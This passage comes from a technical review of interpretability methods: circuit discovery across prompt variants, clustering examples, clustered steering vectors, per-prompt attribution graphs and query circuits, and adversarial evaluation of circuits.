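The most striking case of one-way transfer is entity binding in Qwen. On prompts that ask about the eighth item, the circuit found on those prompts has a faithfulness of 0.93, while the circuit found on first-item prompts has 0.27. The eighth-item circuit does transfer to first-item prompts, where it scores 1.22, compared with 0.80 for the first-item circuit. Rai and colleagues suggest that in one-way transfer, one mechanism may include the other, or two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap.

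Transfer can also fail in one direction simply because one of the circuits is poor, as with the two IOI name orders in GPT-2 small. The ABBA circuit scores 0.59 on ABBA prompts and 0.52 on BABA prompts, so it does nearly as well on the other order as on its own. It still counts as failing to transfer, because the BABA circuit scores 0.85 on BABA prompts. Many of the 86 one-way pairs could have the same explanation, so they are weak evidence for different mechanisms.

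Rai and colleagues rest their claim mainly on the seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers. Three of these compare names with letters in IOI, one in each model. Another, in Llama, compares three-person IOI prompts with prompts that contain a distracting extra sentence. The remaining three compare the eighth position in entity binding with an earlier one. In three of the seven pairs, the failure in one direction exceeds the noise floor by two percentage points or less. The noise floor also treats the circuits as fixed, so it leaves out any instability in the attribution scores that produced them.

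The paired circuits differ in their connections. Their overlap (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either) is between 0.30 and 0.48, compared with 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same variant and 0.026 for two random sets of that size. This supports some diversity within IOI and entity binding, but for far fewer pairs than the 93 with at least one failed transfer.

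### Sorting examples by their attribution scores

In practice, researchers won't know in advance which variants matter. Rai and colleagues therefore propose a way to group examples without labels, which they call DCD-Cluster:

1. Score every connection on every example. Each example then has a vector of scores, with 32,491 entries for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama.
2. Turn the scores into zeros and ones. For each example, find the smallest set of connections that holds 99% of the total absolute score, give those connections a 1, and give the rest a 0.
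3. Use PCA to reduce each vector to 20 numbers.
4. Group the examples with k-means. This algorithm starts from K centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats.
5. Run ordinary circuit discovery, including the averaging, within each group.

Suppose four connections have scores of 6, −3, 0.95 and 0.05 on one example. The absolute scores add up to 10. The first two connections account for 90% of the total and the first three for 99.5%, so the vector becomes (1, 1, 1, 0). An example with scores of −6, 3, 0.95 and 0.05 gets the same vector, although its two largest scores have the opposite signs. The second step therefore cannot separate mechanisms that use the same connections with opposite signs. Rai and colleagues report similar results without this step.

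Grouping could matter for indirect object identification (IOI), where swapping the order of the names inverts the position signal that the same heads pass on. In GPT-2 small, the clusters roughly followed name order, but in Qwen and Llama, prompts with either order fell into the same cluster. Franco and colleagues, who cluster circuits traced from single prompts, found that more detailed information about each connection was crucial for good clusters.

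K-means will split any dataset into K groups, so Rai and colleagues compared the clusters with random groups of the same sizes. On mixtures of different tasks, the method did much better. In all three models, every cluster contained examples of only one task. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits were faithful on IOI prompts and had near-zero faithfulness on almost all sequence-completion prompts, and the reverse held for the sequence-completion circuits. Circuits from random groups were faithful on both tasks, as expected, because each random group contained both tasks.

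Clustering compares less favourably with random grouping within a task. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit had transferred, between 87% and 100% of examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, against 50% for random groups. But only four of the seven pairs gave circuits that clearly covered different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Random groups showed a boundary in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups. This is unsurprising where both circuits transfer, because there may be nothing to separate. Where only one transfers, either the mechanisms are not distinct or the method can't separate them.

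Comparing surface variants may also miss differences that depend on the numbers being added. *ADAG* (2026) traced the same Llama model on all 10,000 two-digit additions and grouped the model's internal features, rather than the prompts, into 256 clusters. One cluster is active mostly when the sum is near 40 or 140, and another when the sum is even. Rephrasing the question would not reveal these differences, so Llama may not add all numbers the same way, even though no pair of addition variants failed in both directions.

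The same result is a problem for any method that puts each example in exactly one group. The prompt 18 + 24 involves both of those clusters, because its answer, 42, is near 40 and even. If ten such rules could apply independently, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and sorting prompts by mechanism would leave few in each group. In such cases, grouping the parts of the computation may work better than grouping the prompts.

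### Sorting examples by interventions

Attribution scores are estimates of what matters, so their errors carry over to the groups based on them. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, group inputs by the results of interventions instead. They start with a hypothesis about what the model stores at some place, such as the position of the box that a question is about. They copy the activation at that place from one prompt into another and check whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts. Two prompts are compatible if the swap works in both directions. The method searches for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are compatible, and puts the remaining inputs in a leftover group.

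Li and colleagues tested the position hypothesis in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on entity-binding prompts with ten items. Only 24% of all pairs were compatible. The hypothesis worked for a group that consisted mostly of questions about the first three items and the last one, while most questions about the middle items fell outside that group. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference and made the hypothesis look mediocre across the whole list.

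Choosing groups by success has a weakness, because swaps can succeed within a group without changing the answer. In another experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that holds the language spoken in a city. Swaps worked only 14.3% of the time overall, but about 98% of the time within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Success within such a group is almost guaranteed, since swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer unchanged. They conclude that the method had found a few language clusters rather than a general representation of language. But in the entity-binding case, the successful group contains several positions, so the swaps had to change the answer.

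### Several steering directions for one concept

In steering, the corresponding claim is that a concept may occupy several regions of activation space, so a single vector suits few inputs or none. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the difference-in-means vector with a small set of vectors and chooses among them for each input. The method acts on the attention heads whose activations best distinguish examples that show the behaviour from those that do not.

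For each of these heads, k-means separately divides the positive and negative activations into n clusters each, with n between 2 and 6. The method pairs each negative cluster with a different positive cluster, and each pair gives a direction from the negative centroid to the positive one. There are n! possible pairings, or 720 for n = 6. IDEEA uses the pairing whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity to one another, on the grounds that they should all represent the same concept.

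While the model runs, one of two rules picks a direction. The "nearest-cluster" rule finds the centroid closest to the current activation and uses the direction of that centroid's pair. The "min-perp" rule uses the direction with the smallest component at right angles to the activation, to disturb the original meaning as little as possible.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit common misconceptions. The score counts answers that are both truthful and informative, because a model can avoid saying anything false by refusing to answer. The "one mean difference" column gives results for inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds one difference-in-means vector per head. SEA projects activations onto directions associated with truthful examples, using the same projection for every input.

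| Model | Unsteered | One mean difference (ITI) | SEA | IDEEA (min-perp) | Automatic number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.873 | 0.785 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.792 | 0.742 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.815 | 0.638 |
| Gemma2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.757 |
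| Gemma2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.271 | 0.572 | 0.403 |

On average, IDEEA improved on the unsteered model by 34.2% with min-perp and 28.5% with nearest-cluster, compared with 17.4% for SEA and 16.2% for the single mean difference. Much of the lead over SEA comes from Gemma2 2B, whose low starting score makes any percentage gain large. Over the other five models in the table, the average gains were about 20% for min-perp, 21% for SEA and 6% for the single mean difference. Grouping beats a single mean direction fairly clearly, though not on every model, but it does not clearly beat every method that treats all inputs alike.

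Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the different kinds of truthful answer, such as confident statements, hedges and refusals. A single direction may push all answers towards the kind the model produces most readily. In Llama2 7B, 31% of answers were refusals with the single direction, compared with 8% with min-perp. But SEA also brought refusals down to 8%, so clustering inputs is not the only way to reduce them.

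They also tested the method on three other tasks in Llama3 8B. In a game about sharing money, nearest-cluster raised four social traits by 292% on average, compared with 269% for the single mean difference and 262% for min-perp. On toxic prompts, nearest-cluster produced safe responses 84.7% of the time and the single mean difference 79.1%, but a sparse autoencoder feature reached 91.7%. The largest difference was in turning left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones, which succeeded 50.6% of the time with min-perp and 36.6% with the single mean difference.

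### When clustered steering reduces to one mean

A method can compute clusters and still treat every input almost identically. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, shows this for CHaRS, a clustered method used to make models less toxic. CHaRS divides toxic activations into clusters with shares pᵢ and centroids μᵢ, and matches each of them to a weighted average bᵢ of the non-toxic centroids. The displacement for cluster i is Dᵢ = bᵢ − μᵢ. The matching uses each non-toxic cluster in proportion to its size, so Σ pᵢbᵢ is the non-toxic mean. Σ pᵢμᵢ is the toxic mean, and therefore

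Σ pᵢDᵢ = Δ

where Δ is the ordinary difference in means. This holds however the method matches the clusters. An activation x receives a mixture of the displacements with weights wᵢ(x), so its shift differs from Δ by

d(x) − Δ = Σ (wᵢ(x) − pᵢ)Dᵢ

If the weights are close to the cluster sizes, every activation moves by almost exactly Δ. With the default settings in the CHaRS code, the weights for a typical token differed from the cluster sizes by only about 2%. Makarov compared the method with adding the difference in means at every layer, in two models and at two strengths. The two were equivalent in all eight tests, within 10% on toxicity and 2% on perplexity (a measure of fluency).

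Makarov then built a version that depends strongly on the input, with 32 clusters and weights concentrated on the nearest ones. At high steering strength, it left 39% less toxicity than the difference in means in Gemma-2-2B and 61% less in Granite-3.1-2B. A control made from the same clusters, which moved every token in nearly the same way, left 30% less in Gemma and 29% less in Granite. So a better single direction may account for much of the improvement, especially in Gemma. IDEEA's results do not include such a control.

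### A distribution of concept vectors

Gaussian concept subspaces also go beyond a single vector, but the variation they describe comes from a different source, the random choice of texts used to train each probe. In *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 5,000 texts that express a concept and 5,000 that do not. They drew 1,000 of each at random, trained a linear probe, and repeated this 1,000 times. They used the mean and variance of each coordinate across the 1,000 probe directions to define a Gaussian distribution, from which they could sample new concept vectors.

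The sampled vectors classified texts about as well as the original probes or better, and those close to the mean did best. For steering, Zhao and colleagues averaged the sampled vectors and used the result to make Llama-2-7B write joyful film reviews when the prompt asked for angry ones. The average of vectors sampled within one standard deviation reached a peak joyfulness score of 2.98, compared with 3.02 for one probe trained on all the data and 1.80 for the difference in means. At those peaks, the averaged vector gave more fluent text than the single probe, scoring 4.86 against 5.92 for repetition and disorder (lower is better).

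These results provide little evidence about whether a concept has several mechanisms. Every random draw comes from the same pool of texts, so if those texts engaged two mechanisms, nearly every probe would blend them in similar proportions. The distribution shows how much the estimated direction varies between samples, and it would narrow if each sample were larger, while real groups of inputs would stay just as far apart. If anything, the steering experiment supports averaging, since its best vector was an average of averages.

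### Choosing the number of groups

Averaging within mechanisms is hard because researchers seldom know how many mechanisms there are. For mixtures of tasks, Rai and colleagues chose the number of clusters with the gap statistic, which compares the tightness of the clusters with that expected in data spread evenly over the same range. Within a single task, this method split the data too finely, giving a median of 10 clusters where there were only two or three variants. They therefore set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which they knew because they had written the variants themselves. A researcher with an unfamiliar dataset would not know that number.

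IDEEA chose the number of clusters for min-perp by searching over steering scores, and the best number ranged from 2 to 6 across the six models. When Wang, Li and colleagues instead used a measure of cluster quality to choose the numbers for each head, the method beat the single mean difference on only one model, Llama2 7B. That version also dropped the fixed pairing of clusters, which by itself lowered performance somewhat. Still, the number of clusters that best describes the activations was evidently not the best number for steering. The groups found by searching over steering scores are therefore useful for steering but need not correspond to mechanisms.

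### Assigning new inputs

DCD-Cluster has no rule for assigning a prompt from outside the original dataset to a cluster, and Rai and colleagues leave this as an open question. One could compare the prompt's attribution scores with those of the clusters, but computing the scores requires the correct answer and a corrupted version of the prompt. These are easy to supply when the prompt comes from a template, but hard to supply for an ordinary conversation. To check that their circuits cover the data, Rai and colleagues try every circuit on each test example and use the score of the most faithful one.

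Steering methods can assign an input to a group more easily, because they need only its activation and the distance or angle from that activation to a few stored vectors. Li and colleagues train a classifier to predict an input's group. In the entity-binding task, a simple position-based rule selected a group of new prompts in which 81% of pairs were compatible, and a classifier using sparse autoencoder features raised this to 97%. That is a large improvement on the 24% for all pairs, although the new prompts came from the same template as the old ones.

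### Mechanisms too rare to form a group

Grouping helps least with rare mechanisms, which are also the ones an overall average hides most thoroughly. A mechanism with a 1% share appears in about six of 600 examples. Whether k-means gives those six their own centre depends on how much this reduces the average squared distance between examples and their centres. By the variance formula given earlier, a separate centre for a group with share p at distance δ from the rest reduces this average by p(1 − p)δ². Cutting one large bell-shaped cloud in half reduces it by about 0.64σ², where σ is the cloud's standard deviation in the direction of the cut. With p = 0.01, the rare group therefore gets the next centre only if it lies more than about eight standard deviations away. A larger K makes a separate centre more likely, but it also divides the common mechanisms into more pieces.

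Rai and colleagues varied the proportions in their mixing experiments in steps of 10%, so they did not test shares this small. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit had 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's faithfulness when IOI made up 30% of the examples, and matched it at 40%. They acknowledge that averaging may recover only part of a mechanism that few examples use.

A leftover group at least keeps unexplained inputs from distorting the explanation of the others. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses one in a related method, which divides inputs among several candidate explanations and requires each to reach a minimum faithfulness on its share. Inputs that fit none go to a trivial model that explains nothing, and the paper reports the proportion assigned to the other explanations as the combined explanation's "strength". At a strength of 95%,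 the unexplained 5% of inputs could still involve several unrelated mechanisms, which averaging over those inputs would merge again.

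## The view that each example needs its own explanation

Researchers can trace a mechanism on a single input even if too few inputs use it to form a group. Some would trace common mechanisms this way too, because they want to know why a model gave a particular answer, which an average over a dataset does not show. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the example of a medical model that decides whether a patient should have surgery. Its users need to know that this decision does not rest on a spurious cue. A circuit averaged over thousands of medical questions could be accurate for most of them and still be wrong for this patient.

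### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a model produced one token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents Anthropic's version. It uses features as nodes instead of neurons, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The features come from a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The training loss penalises errors in the outputs and the use of many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

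Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*, a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer test model, the copy's top next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts, in a test that left out tokens the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the copy for each prompt they study. They add back the transcoder's error at each point and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. This guarantees that the adjusted copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

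With attention fixed, the direct effects between features are linear. Let aₛ be the activation of a source feature s, and let w be the total weight of the direct paths from s to a target feature t on this prompt. The edge from s to t is then

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

The edges into a feature in the graph add up to its input. If a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a "say a capital" feature and −1 from an error term, its input is 4. On another prompt, the activations and attention patterns are different, so the edge from the "Texas" feature to the "Austin" feature may be much weaker or absent.

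A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, including through indirect paths. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. They then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group features with similar roles by hand. The explanation of one prompt thus relies on many other texts, both to train the features and to name them.

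### Checking a graph by intervention

Because a graph describes the adjusted copy, it gives only hypotheses about the original model. Researchers test these by changing features in the original and checking whether the effects match the graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph showed two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When they pushed the "Dallas" features to negative values, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

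The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths on almost every prompt they investigated. For the sum 36 + 59, one path in Haiku estimates the answer's rough size, while another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. So a single input can involve several mechanisms, and intervening on them doesn't always have the expected effect.

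These interventions are a fairly lenient test. They change groups of features at once, hold attention fixed, and usually use the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Within that range, the procedure guarantees some agreement with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 across pairs of features. They then made the same changes in the adjusted copy and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences in size and direction grew over further layers, so a graph is more reliable about short steps than about long chains.

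### What attribution graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason for the failures is that the graphs don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the tokens of option B, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

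The transcoder's errors can also hide a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which have no inputs in the graph, so the researchers could not find out what had set off the refusal.

A third gap is that a graph shows only active features, so it leaves out features that were suppressed. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names switch off. Explaining why the model made up an answer requires knowing why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", so the explanation of one input depended on a second, contrasting input.

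These gaps make it hard to interpret a mechanism's absence from a graph. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with that word, but they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have lacked the right feature. They also warn that in a safety audit, a graph that shows nothing wrong is only modest evidence that the model is safe.

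### Tracing neurons instead of features

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* questions the need for a transcoder. An MLP block expands its input into a large set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the block's output after that projection. The paper uses the neurons themselves, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller on a test of subject-verb agreement. It also replaces integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes per example, with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear operations as linear around the current input and needs only one. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness, and neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

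Those scores are averages over a training set, but the paper also traces single prompts. For the Dallas question in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers kept the 257 neurons that each had a score of at least 0.5% of the total for the model's top five next tokens. They then picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These neurons fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of one group at a time changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fitted their supposed roles.

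The two-step mechanism is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's features, because this is a different model and the method uses no transcoder. The match between the groups is weaker evidence, because the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit and the researchers chose them with the earlier result in mind. Using neurons removes the error terms, but RelP holds attention patterns fixed, as attribution graphs do, so it shares their largest gap.

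### Query circuits

Wu and Barez also work inside the original model, but with connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks. They aim to find a small set of these connections, which they call a *query circuit*, that reproduces the model's behaviour on a single prompt.

They first needed a different measure of faithfulness. The usual ratio divides by the gap between the model's scores on the original and corrupted prompts, and for a single prompt this gap can be tiny. On one multiple-choice question, the model scored −0.04, the model on the corrupted question −0.16, and the circuit 0.10. The usual ratio is 0.26 / 0.12, or about 2.2, although 1 is supposed to mean a perfect match. Wu and Barez instead use

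NDF = 1 − min(|L(M) − L(C)| / |L(M) − L(M′)|, 1)

where L(M) is the model's score, L(C) the circuit's, and L(M′) the model's score on the corrupted prompt. NDF stands for normalised deviation faithfulness. It lies between 0 and 1 and penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. In the example, the circuit misses by 0.14, which is more than the gap of 0.12, so its NDF is 0.

The usual way of finding circuits worked poorly on single prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 connections recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on the prompt used to find them. A circuit of the same size, found using scores averaged over the dataset, recovered about 65% of performance on the dataset. Wu and Barez explain that gradients on one input are noisy, and that averaging dilutes connections that score highly only occasionally. They advocate single-input explanations, but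 these results are evidence for averaging.

Their solution is to build ten circuits for each question and keep the one with the highest NDF on the original wording. A language model writes nine paraphrases of the question, and the method scores the connections separately on the original and on each paraphrase, building one circuit from each set of scores. They tested this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Circuits of 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the model's 386,713, had an average NDF of about 0.6. Without the paraphrases, circuits needed about 200,000 connections, or 52%, to reach that level. Averaging the scores over the ten versions did no better than using the original alone, perhaps because it reduced the scores of connections that mattered only for the original wording.

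The 0.6 is itself an average over questions. Circuits that scored 1 on 60% of questions and 0 on the rest would give the same figure. Random circuits scored between 0.1 and 0.2, so the right baseline is that range rather than zero.

A more serious worry is overfitting. The method picks the best of ten circuits using the same score it reports, and there are no other examples of the same prompt to test the choice on. Wu and Barez found that the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 connections, so selection alone does not explain the result. However, they also had some success finding small faithful circuits when they added random noise to the original scores instead of using paraphrases. This suggests that part of the gain comes from trying many similar sets of connections.

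They also compared seven circuits for one randomly chosen IOI prompt: one from the prompt itself, five from other prompts used as paraphrases, and one from scores averaged over the dataset. Each circuit had 500 connections, and 66 appeared in all seven. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of each circuit's connections were not shared by all seven. More generally, 30% to 50% of a query circuit's connections also appeared in the dataset circuit. The rest may be specific to the prompt or may be noise.

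In a further test, Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed strong gender bias, and built ten circuits for each. They removed the gender-related sparse autoencoder features in the circuit with the highest NDF, and then did the same for the one with the lowest. The bias fell by 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst, so a high NDF is somewhat useful for predicting the effects of other interventions. But both effects were small in terms of probability, with reductions of 0.063 and 0.011 from a starting bias of 0.54.

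Even a perfect query circuit explains an answer only relative to the corrupted prompt. For MMLU, Wu and Barez corrupted each prompt by replacing the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keeping the answer options, so the resulting circuit contains the connections that relate the question to the options. If they had instead changed the option labels from letters to numbers, they would mainly have found connections that match labels.

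### Explaining one attention decision

Franco and colleagues address the question that attribution graphs leave open, which is why a head attends where it does. Their method is called ACC++, after "attention-causal communication". A head at token position d gives each earlier position s a score,

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions and Ω is a matrix built from the head's weights. A singular value decomposition breaks Ω into pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ with strengths σₖ:

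score = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

The vector x_d is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. ACC++ treats the part of one component's output along one direction uₖ as a candidate *signal*. Each candidate adds a definite amount to the score.

The attention weight on a position depends on the scores of all positions, because the head converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A signal that adds 3 to every position's score therefore changes none of the weights. For this reason, ACC++ estimates each candidate's effect on the weight itself. It removes the candidates one by one, starting with the largest effect, until the weight falls below a threshold, and reports the removed candidates as the signals that caused the attention. It does the same for x_s, and then repeats the process for each earlier head that sent a signal. The process starts from the components that directly affect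 the logit of the answer.

ACC++ needs only one forward pass, with no replacement model and no corrupted prompt. Its circuits are also much smaller than those from the earlier version of the method. For IOI in Gemma-2 2B, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215. However, ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal, so it and attribution graphs cover different parts of the computation. Franco and colleagues also set the threshold by a rule of thumb.

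To describe the signals in words, they collected texts in which each signal was strong and asked a language model for a short description. A judge model then used the description to tell those texts from random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strong texts. The signals came from 100 IOI prompts per model:

| Model | Signals tested | Interpretable | Judge's median accuracy |
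|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

For comparison, descriptions of sparse autoencoder features had a median accuracy of 0.76 in earlier work. "Interpretable" is a weak standard here because it means only that a description does better than chance. The interpretable share is also lowest in the largest model, which is tiny by current standards.

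### IOI circuits across prompts and languages

Because ACC++ gives every prompt its own circuit, Franco and colleagues could check which differences between prompts change the circuit. They measured the distance between two circuits as the share of signals the two did not have in common, and clustered the prompts by this distance. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, with no clear subdivision by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the wording of the templates, such as whether a sentence began with "While" or "Then". Sorting IOI prompts by name order in advance would therefore have produced the right groups for GPT-2 small but missed the main differences in Pythia-160M.

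Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2, written (9,9), copies the right name to the output for both name orders. The split arises because the combined signals that determine where the head attends have a negative cosine similarity between the two orders, so they point in partly opposite directions. An average over both orders would cancel part of these signals, so it would correctly show that (9,9) matters but obscure how the head finds the name.

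In a BABA prompt, where the answer is the second name, four heads mark that name with a signal that the language model describes as "second item in a parallel pair", and head (9,9) attends to the marked name. This mechanism cannot work for an ABBA prompt, where the answer is the first name. The signals in ABBA prompts have vaguer descriptions about parallel or repeated structure. These descriptions are suggestive at best, but the difference in the signals does not depend on them. The difference also agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that a position signal that helps with one name order hurts with the other.

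Franco and colleagues repeated the analysis with IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. Many components were the same in every language, but the signals they received often differed. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed the most. Across language pairs, the distance between circuits correlated with how far apart the languages are in syntax (r = 0.83) and in ancestry (r = 0.88). The correlations were similar in Gemma-2 2B. They are tentative because four languages make only six pairs, but they suggest that the differences between circuits are not random.

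### The cost of one explanation per input

Computing time is no longer the main obstacle. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that one attribution graph takes from a few seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. Wu and Barez compute a query circuit with nine paraphrases in about 132 seconds. Patching one connection at a time took about five hours for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large. Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute, but researchers do it only once per model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a library tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

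Reading the graphs takes much longer. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one or two hours. Testing that picture takes more time. Anthropic estimates a few hours of effort for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours each, the 600 examples that Rai and colleagues used to find one circuit would take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. Longer prompts and answers add to the work. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traces programming tasks, skips prompts of more than 550 characters. A long answer needs a separate graph for each token, so *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) limits the work by tracing only selected tokens in a model's written reasoning.

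Automation could reduce the reading time. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features, so that researchers can search many graphs for interesting ones. Its grouping ignores where a feature is active and which other features it affects, although human readers rely on both. Mistakes are likely even with more context. Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, where they could check every two-digit sum, and found that they had mislabelled many features when they worked from sample texts alone.

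### From single inputs to general claims

Critics can accept every step of an explanation and still object that it covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs", which show that a mechanism operates in some context but not how often. They also describe their examples as a biased sample, since they published the cases in which the method worked. In the ACC++ work, Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their clusters do not show how the model fails.

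The usual reply is that researchers can collect explanations of single inputs and compare them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* took the highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron and scaled its activation on 50 questions about state capitals. On most of them, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The claim about the neuron started from single prompts, and the experiment extended it to a dataset by testing each question. *CodeCircuit* collects graphs for both correct and incorrect code and labels each one accordingly.

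Comparing examples doesn't require averaging them. Franco and colleagues represent a cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. Because this circuit comes from an actual prompt, it can't combine steps that never occur together, whereas a mean can.

Comparing graphs across prompts requires units that recur from one prompt to the next, and transcoder features often don't. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into several narrower features. Two graphs can therefore share few features even if the model does much the same thing on both prompts. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat the overlap they find as a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalises.

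Ameisen and colleagues also use averages themselves to study how features interact across prompts. Any two features i and j have a fixed weight Vᵢⱼ, which gives the strength of the direct path from i to j. Many large weights connect features that are never active together, so these weights have no effect in practice. To filter them out, they multiply each weight by a statistic computed over many texts:

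Vᵢⱼ · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two activations and E is the mean. The result is close to an average of the direct connections in many attribution graphs, with more weight on texts where j is strongly active. For a feature that promotes the names of games, ranking connections this way turned up a much larger number of understandable connections than ranking them by raw weights. But if feature i always silences feature j, the product aᵢaⱼ is zero on every text, so the average shows no connection between them, however strong the suppression.

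## The view that safety depends on the worst cases

Tracing a single prompt can reveal a rare mechanism, but only if the researcher picks a prompt that triggers it. Some safety researchers therefore look for the inputs on which a model, or an explanation of it, fails most badly, or estimate how often such inputs occur, rather than trusting averages or hand-picked examples. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give two reasons to care about behaviour too rare to appear in training. A model may process far more inputs after release than in training, which matters if even one failure would be catastrophic. The inputs may also change after release, especially if attackers choose them, and a rare failure can then become common.

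### Testing circuits on their worst inputs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) made an early application of this standard to circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They argue that researchers do not understand a model if their circuit behaves differently from it on some of the task's inputs, and that attackers or optimisation pressure could exploit those exceptions. They tested three published circuits: Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI; one for "greater-than" prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17", where the model has to give a two-digit number above 32; and one for docstrings, where the model has to name the next parameter in the description of a Python function.

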